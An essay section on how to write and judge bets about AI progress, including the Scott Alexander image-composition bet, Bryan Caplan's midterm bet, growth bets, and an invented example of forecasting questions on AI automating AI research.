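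### Present systems and odd cases

Barnett looked through the MATH benchmark only after betting on it. Testing the best available AI against proposed criteria can reveal problems with them early. If today's systems meet the criteria for something both sides agree they can't do, the criteria are wrong. Trying several thresholds also helps if they are far enough apart. *Hurtling through 2026* reviews forecasts about AI films and concludes that the low and high thresholds were too close, because most of the difficulty of making a good film longer than ten minutes might lie in making one coherent four-minute scene.

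The answers to some questions depend on whether anyone attempts the task. The AI Forecasting Dictionary gives the example of predicting when an AI would play Angry Birds better than any person. Few researchers seemed interested in the annual competition, so a forecast would mostly have been about whether a capable team decided to enter. Metaculus's easier AGI question has the same problem with its Montezuma's Revenge requirement.

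In August 2026, the philosopher William MacAskill, the economist Benjamin Moll and three others made a bet that shows how people can deal with odd cases. *Bet on Explosive AI-Driven Growth* (2026) sets $60,000 against $240,000 on whether US economic output per person will grow by at least 15% within a year before the end of 2033. MacAskill's side wins if it does. The bettors negotiated in public, and within two days of Moll's proposal they had dealt with two ways the official statistics could mislead them.

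Recovery from a recession could produce high growth without making people richer than before. If output per person fell from 100 to 85 and then recovered to 98, it would have grown by 15% even though it was still below its earlier level. The bettors therefore measure growth from the previous peak. Statisticians might also one day count AI systems as part of the population, so the rules specify human beings only. If growth is between 14.5% and 15.5%, the bettors will use the government's third estimate for that quarter.

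These short rules could prevent an expensive argument. The terms still differ from the title in one way, because they don't require AI to have caused the growth. That may have been sensible, since proving the cause could be much harder than measuring the growth. But the bettors should say in advance what they would conclude from a boom that had little to do with AI.

### Five pictures and a judge

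Even careful criteria leave something for a judge to decide. In June 2022 the blogger Scott Alexander noticed that OpenAI's image model DALL-E 2 could draw most of the things in a complicated prompt but often combined them wrongly. He expected slightly better models to fix most of this. A commenter called Vitor thought the failures went to the heart of the matter, because getting such pictures right required "an actual internal world model". They bet $100 on how the best image model would do on June 1, 2025, as Alexander recounts in *Now I Really Won That AI Bet* (2025). It would get ten attempts at each of these:

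1. A stained-glass picture of a library, where a woman has a raven on her shoulder and the raven has a key in its mouth.
2. An oil painting set in a factory, where a man is looking at a cat wearing a top hat.
3. Digital art of a child crossing a desert on a llama with a bell on its tail.
4. A 3D render of a fox wearing lipstick, held by an astronaut in space.
5. Pixel art of a farmer with a red basketball inside a cathedral.

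Alexander would win if, for at least three of the five prompts, the model produced at least one picture that was correct in every detail. If he and Vitor disagreed, the writer Gwern would decide.

Three months later, Alexander declared victory in *I Won My Three Year AI Progress Bet In Three Months*. Google's Imagen model did not generate people, so he had replaced them with robots. He thought it had got the cat, the llama and the basketball right, provided that a robot in a hat counted as an attempt at a farmer. Many readers disagreed. Surge AI, which employs people to evaluate AI, asked ten of its evaluators to judge the pictures. Only the cat clearly passed. The evaluators split evenly on whether the llama had a bell on its tail, and none of them thought the robot looked like a farmer.

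Surge AI also had people guess the prompts from the pictures, and none of the guesses it published put the bell on the llama's tail. Having people guess is a good way to check a judge, because someone who knows what a picture is supposed to contain can easily see it there. Alexander withdrew his claim and agreed to wait.

The prompts were not entirely clear. Some of Surge AI's raters pointed out that the man could be the one wearing the top hat. In January 2024 Surge AI tested two newer models and found that DALL-E 3 satisfied two prompts and Midjourney none. Metaculus' *In 2023, will an image model win Scott Alexander’s bet on compositionality* (2022) asked whether a model would win "to Edwin Chen's satisfaction". Chen is the head of Surge AI. The page shows a community forecast of 90%, but the question resolved No. Because the resolution depended on Chen's judgment, someone could have predicted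 the models' performance perfectly and still gotten the question wrong.

In December 2024, *Checking in on Scott's composition image bet with Imagen 3* gave Google's Imagen 3 four out of five, while Alexander gave the same model's pictures three. This difference did not need settling, because on June 1, 2025 ChatGPT's 4o model got all five right on the first try. Gwern agreed that Alexander had won, though he had to decide whether the basketball was red or orange. He accepted it as red because the whole picture had a yellow tint.

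The judges did their job well. Alexander, who had a stake in the result, made a mistake that outsiders corrected. By 2025 hardly anyone disputed who had won, but people still disagreed about whether the model understood anything.

In *Scott Alexander's Misleading Victory Lap*, Marcus accepted that Alexander had won but denied that AI had mastered compositionality, the ability to build a whole correctly from its parts. The prompts had been public for three years, so companies could have trained their models on them. Within minutes he found other prompts that the same model got wrong. When he asked for a bear with three heads, for example, it drew a bear with two. He predicted that such failures would still be easy to find at the end of 2027.

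When a reader raised a similar worry, Alexander replied that the models did about as well on new prompts of the same difficulty, which makes special training an unlikely explanation. His own post showed the model failing on a harder prompt. Models have improved since then. Willison posted a picture from April 2026 in which a horse rides an astronaut, who rides a pelican, which rides a bicycle. One impressive picture can't refute Marcus's prediction about how easy failures are to find. Marcus and Alexander could test it by having a judge write prompts and keep them secret until the deadline.

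Better prompts would not settle the question about understanding. Alexander thinks that matching deep enough patterns is what people call "real understanding". Someone who disagrees could conclude from the same five correct pictures that drawing them never required understanding. Alexander and Vitor had not written down which conclusion success would support. The bet did settle whether image models would soon follow prompts of this kind, and the result is strong evidence against the view that this would require a new paradigm. The remaining dispute may be partly about what "understanding" means.

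### When a bettor is the judge

The economist Bryan Caplan took a different approach when he bet against Barnett in January 2023. ChatGPT had just earned a D on his labor economics midterm, and Caplan thought the excitement about AI looked like mass hysteria. *AI Bet!* lets Barnett choose any AI to take Caplan's six most recent midterms by January 30, 2029, with Caplan grading them. Barnett wins $500 if the AI gets an A on at least five, and otherwise Caplan wins $500.

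Caplan makes the initial judgment, but Barnett can appeal to the economist Alex Tabarrok if he thinks an exam or a grade was unfair. Tabarrok can then exclude that exam and replace it with the previous one. If he excludes more than four, the bet is cancelled.

Two months later OpenAI released GPT-4. In *GPT-4 takes Bryan Caplan's midterm and gets an A*, Barnett gave it the exam that ChatGPT had done badly on and scored it 66 out of 100. *GPT Retakes My Midterm and Gets an A* reports that Caplan graded a separate attempt and gave it 73, also an A. The scores aren't directly comparable because the answers were different, but there is no sign that Caplan graded in his own favor. He first suspected that the model had seen the answers on his blog, but *GPT-4 Takes a New Midterm and Gets an A* reports that it then scored 74 out of 90 on a new midterm.

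Caplan's honesty doesn't make his exams a good measure of how well AI understands economics. The same spring, GPT-4 scored 4 out of 90 on questions from another economist's final exams, according to *GPT-4 Fails Economics* (2023), a post on Steven Landsburg's blog. Anyone who used either result to report that AI could or couldn't pass university economics would have been generalizing from one professor's exams.

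Caplan did not concede after GPT-4's first A, because he still saw a 10 to 15% chance of winning by luck. But he said that relying on how often new technologies disappoint had failed him. He would have expected a C that year, a B in three years, and an even mix of As and Bs by 2029. If he had published that forecast in January, readers could have seen at once how far GPT-4 had exceeded it.

Caplan learned that AI could pass his exams sooner than he had thought, but that was compatible with his broader view that AI would take decades to transform the economy, as electricity did. He still held that view when he made a later bet with Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of Open Philanthropy. *My Feast-or-Famine AI Bet with Holden Karnofsky* describes the terms. Karnofsky wins $5,000 if world output in some year by the end of 2044 is at least four times its 2024 level, or at most half of it. Otherwise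 he pays Caplan $1,000.

Karnofsky and Caplan put the spirit of their bet above its letter. Output levels count "conceptually, as opposed to officially", so Caplan will try to include goods that AI systems make in outer space, even if no country's statistics record them. Karnofsky wins if Caplan finds it plausible that output passed one of the thresholds, and Caplan has named three people who can take over as judge if necessary. MacAskill and Moll put the letter first by relying on a single government data series, and they left the choice of an arbiter for later. Their terms leave less room for argument if the economy grows normally, but Karnofsky and Caplan's are better suited to a very strange future.

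Resolving a claim by its exact wording can produce a result that many bettors find absurd. In 2025 *Time* magazine named the "Architects of AI" as its person of the year. 404 Media's *Architects of AI Wins Time Person of the Year* reports that two betting sites ruled that this did not count as "AI". People had bet more than $6 million on AI at one of the sites. Resolving a claim by its intent avoids such results but requires a judge whom both sides trust. Two bettors who know each other can find one much more easily than thousands of strangers can.

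### "AI will soon automate AI research"

An invented example illustrates the six practices. Mira and Leo disagree about the claim "AI will soon automate AI research." They start by restating it without the word "automate". Mira means that at the end of 2028, at least one leading AI company could keep at least three quarters of its pace of progress for six months if all its human researchers stopped work. She gives this a 50% chance and Leo gives it 10%. No company is likely to run this test, so they look for questions that somebody could judge.

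They make conditional forecasts for four candidates:

| Candidate, by the end of 2028 | Chance of yes (Mira, Leo) | Mira's larger claim if yes, if no | Leo's larger claim if yes, if no | Gap if yes, if no |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI writes 95% of a leading company's code | 95%, 95% | 50%, 50% | 10%, 10% | 40, 40 |
| AI matches researchers in a blind test | 60%, 20% | 70%, 20% | 30%, 5% | 40, 15 |
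| Old projects need far fewer human hours | 40%, 5% | 80%, 30% | 48%, 8% | 32, 22 |
| AI makes research four times as fast | 50%, 15% | 70%, 30% | 27%, 7% | 43, 23 |

They drop the question about code because its answer would change neither forecast. If they put the chance of a yes on the blind test at 40%, the average of their two probabilities, they should expect the test to narrow the gap between their forecasts from 40 points to 25 (0.4 × 40 + 0.6 × 15). The same calculation gives an expected gap of about 24 points for the question about hours and 30 for the one about speed.

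Next they write down what the answers would mean. Both agree that success in the blind test would show that AI can solve research problems people have chosen, but not that it can choose good problems itself. Three yeses would raise Leo's forecast for the larger claim to 75%, and three noes would lower Mira's to 10%.

They then check that the three proxies have different faults. The blind test could mislead them if its problems were unusually tidy. The hours could be wrong if a company kept poor records, and an estimate of speed could overstate AI's contribution if some of the progress came from buying more chips. A single mistake is unlikely to affect all three. They decide to score each question separately, because a majority vote would hide which one had failed.

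They also want a question that captures the larger claim more directly, so they forecast what share of a named panel will accept it in January 2029. Both expect 80% of the panel to accept the claim if it is true and 10% if it is false. Mira's mean forecast is therefore 0.5 × 80 + 0.5 × 10, or 45%, and Leo's is 0.1 × 80 + 0.9 × 10, or 17%. These forecasts differ from their probabilities that the claim is true, which are 50% for Mira and 10% for Leo, so they record those probabilities separately.

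Trying the questions on present systems led to several changes. RE-Bench had been considered, but AI had passed its expert score by the end of 2025 and companies still employed researchers. The speedup threshold was originally two times, but was raised to four because METR's report on Anthropic implied a speedup of about 1.7 times in 2026, with a lot of uncertainty.

One of their odd cases is a company that dismisses half its researchers because it has run out of money, so they count the hours needed for a project, not the number of staff. They use a fixed list of projects from 2026 because people might move on to new kinds of research as AI takes over the old ones. If nobody runs the blind test, that question is void. They redo their forecasts after each change, and the numbers in both tables are for the final wording.

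Finally, they choose a computer scientist they both trust as judge, and a second one as backup. The letter governs the numbers, so 9 successes out of 20 are not 10. If something happens that the rules did not foresee, the judge can consult the larger claim to see what they were trying to measure, and may declare a question void but not reverse its result. These are the questions they sign:

| Question, for December 31, 2028 unless it gives another date | Mira | Leo |
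|---|---|---|
| In a blind test, will reviewers rate AI agents' work at least as highly as human researchers' on 10 or more of 20 AI research problems that people have solved but not published? The agents get no human help. | 60% | 20% |
| Will an outside audit find that a leading AI company could repeat 50 listed projects from 2026 with less than 10% of the original human hours? | 40% | 5% |
| Will an outside evaluator with access to a leading company's records give a central estimate that AI has made its research at least four times as fast as it would be without AI? | 50% | 15% |
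| What share of 15 named researchers will accept the larger claim in January 2029? Squared error decides the score, so answer with the mean. | 45% | 17% |
| What is the probability that the larger claim is true? Nobody scores this answer. | 50% | 10% |
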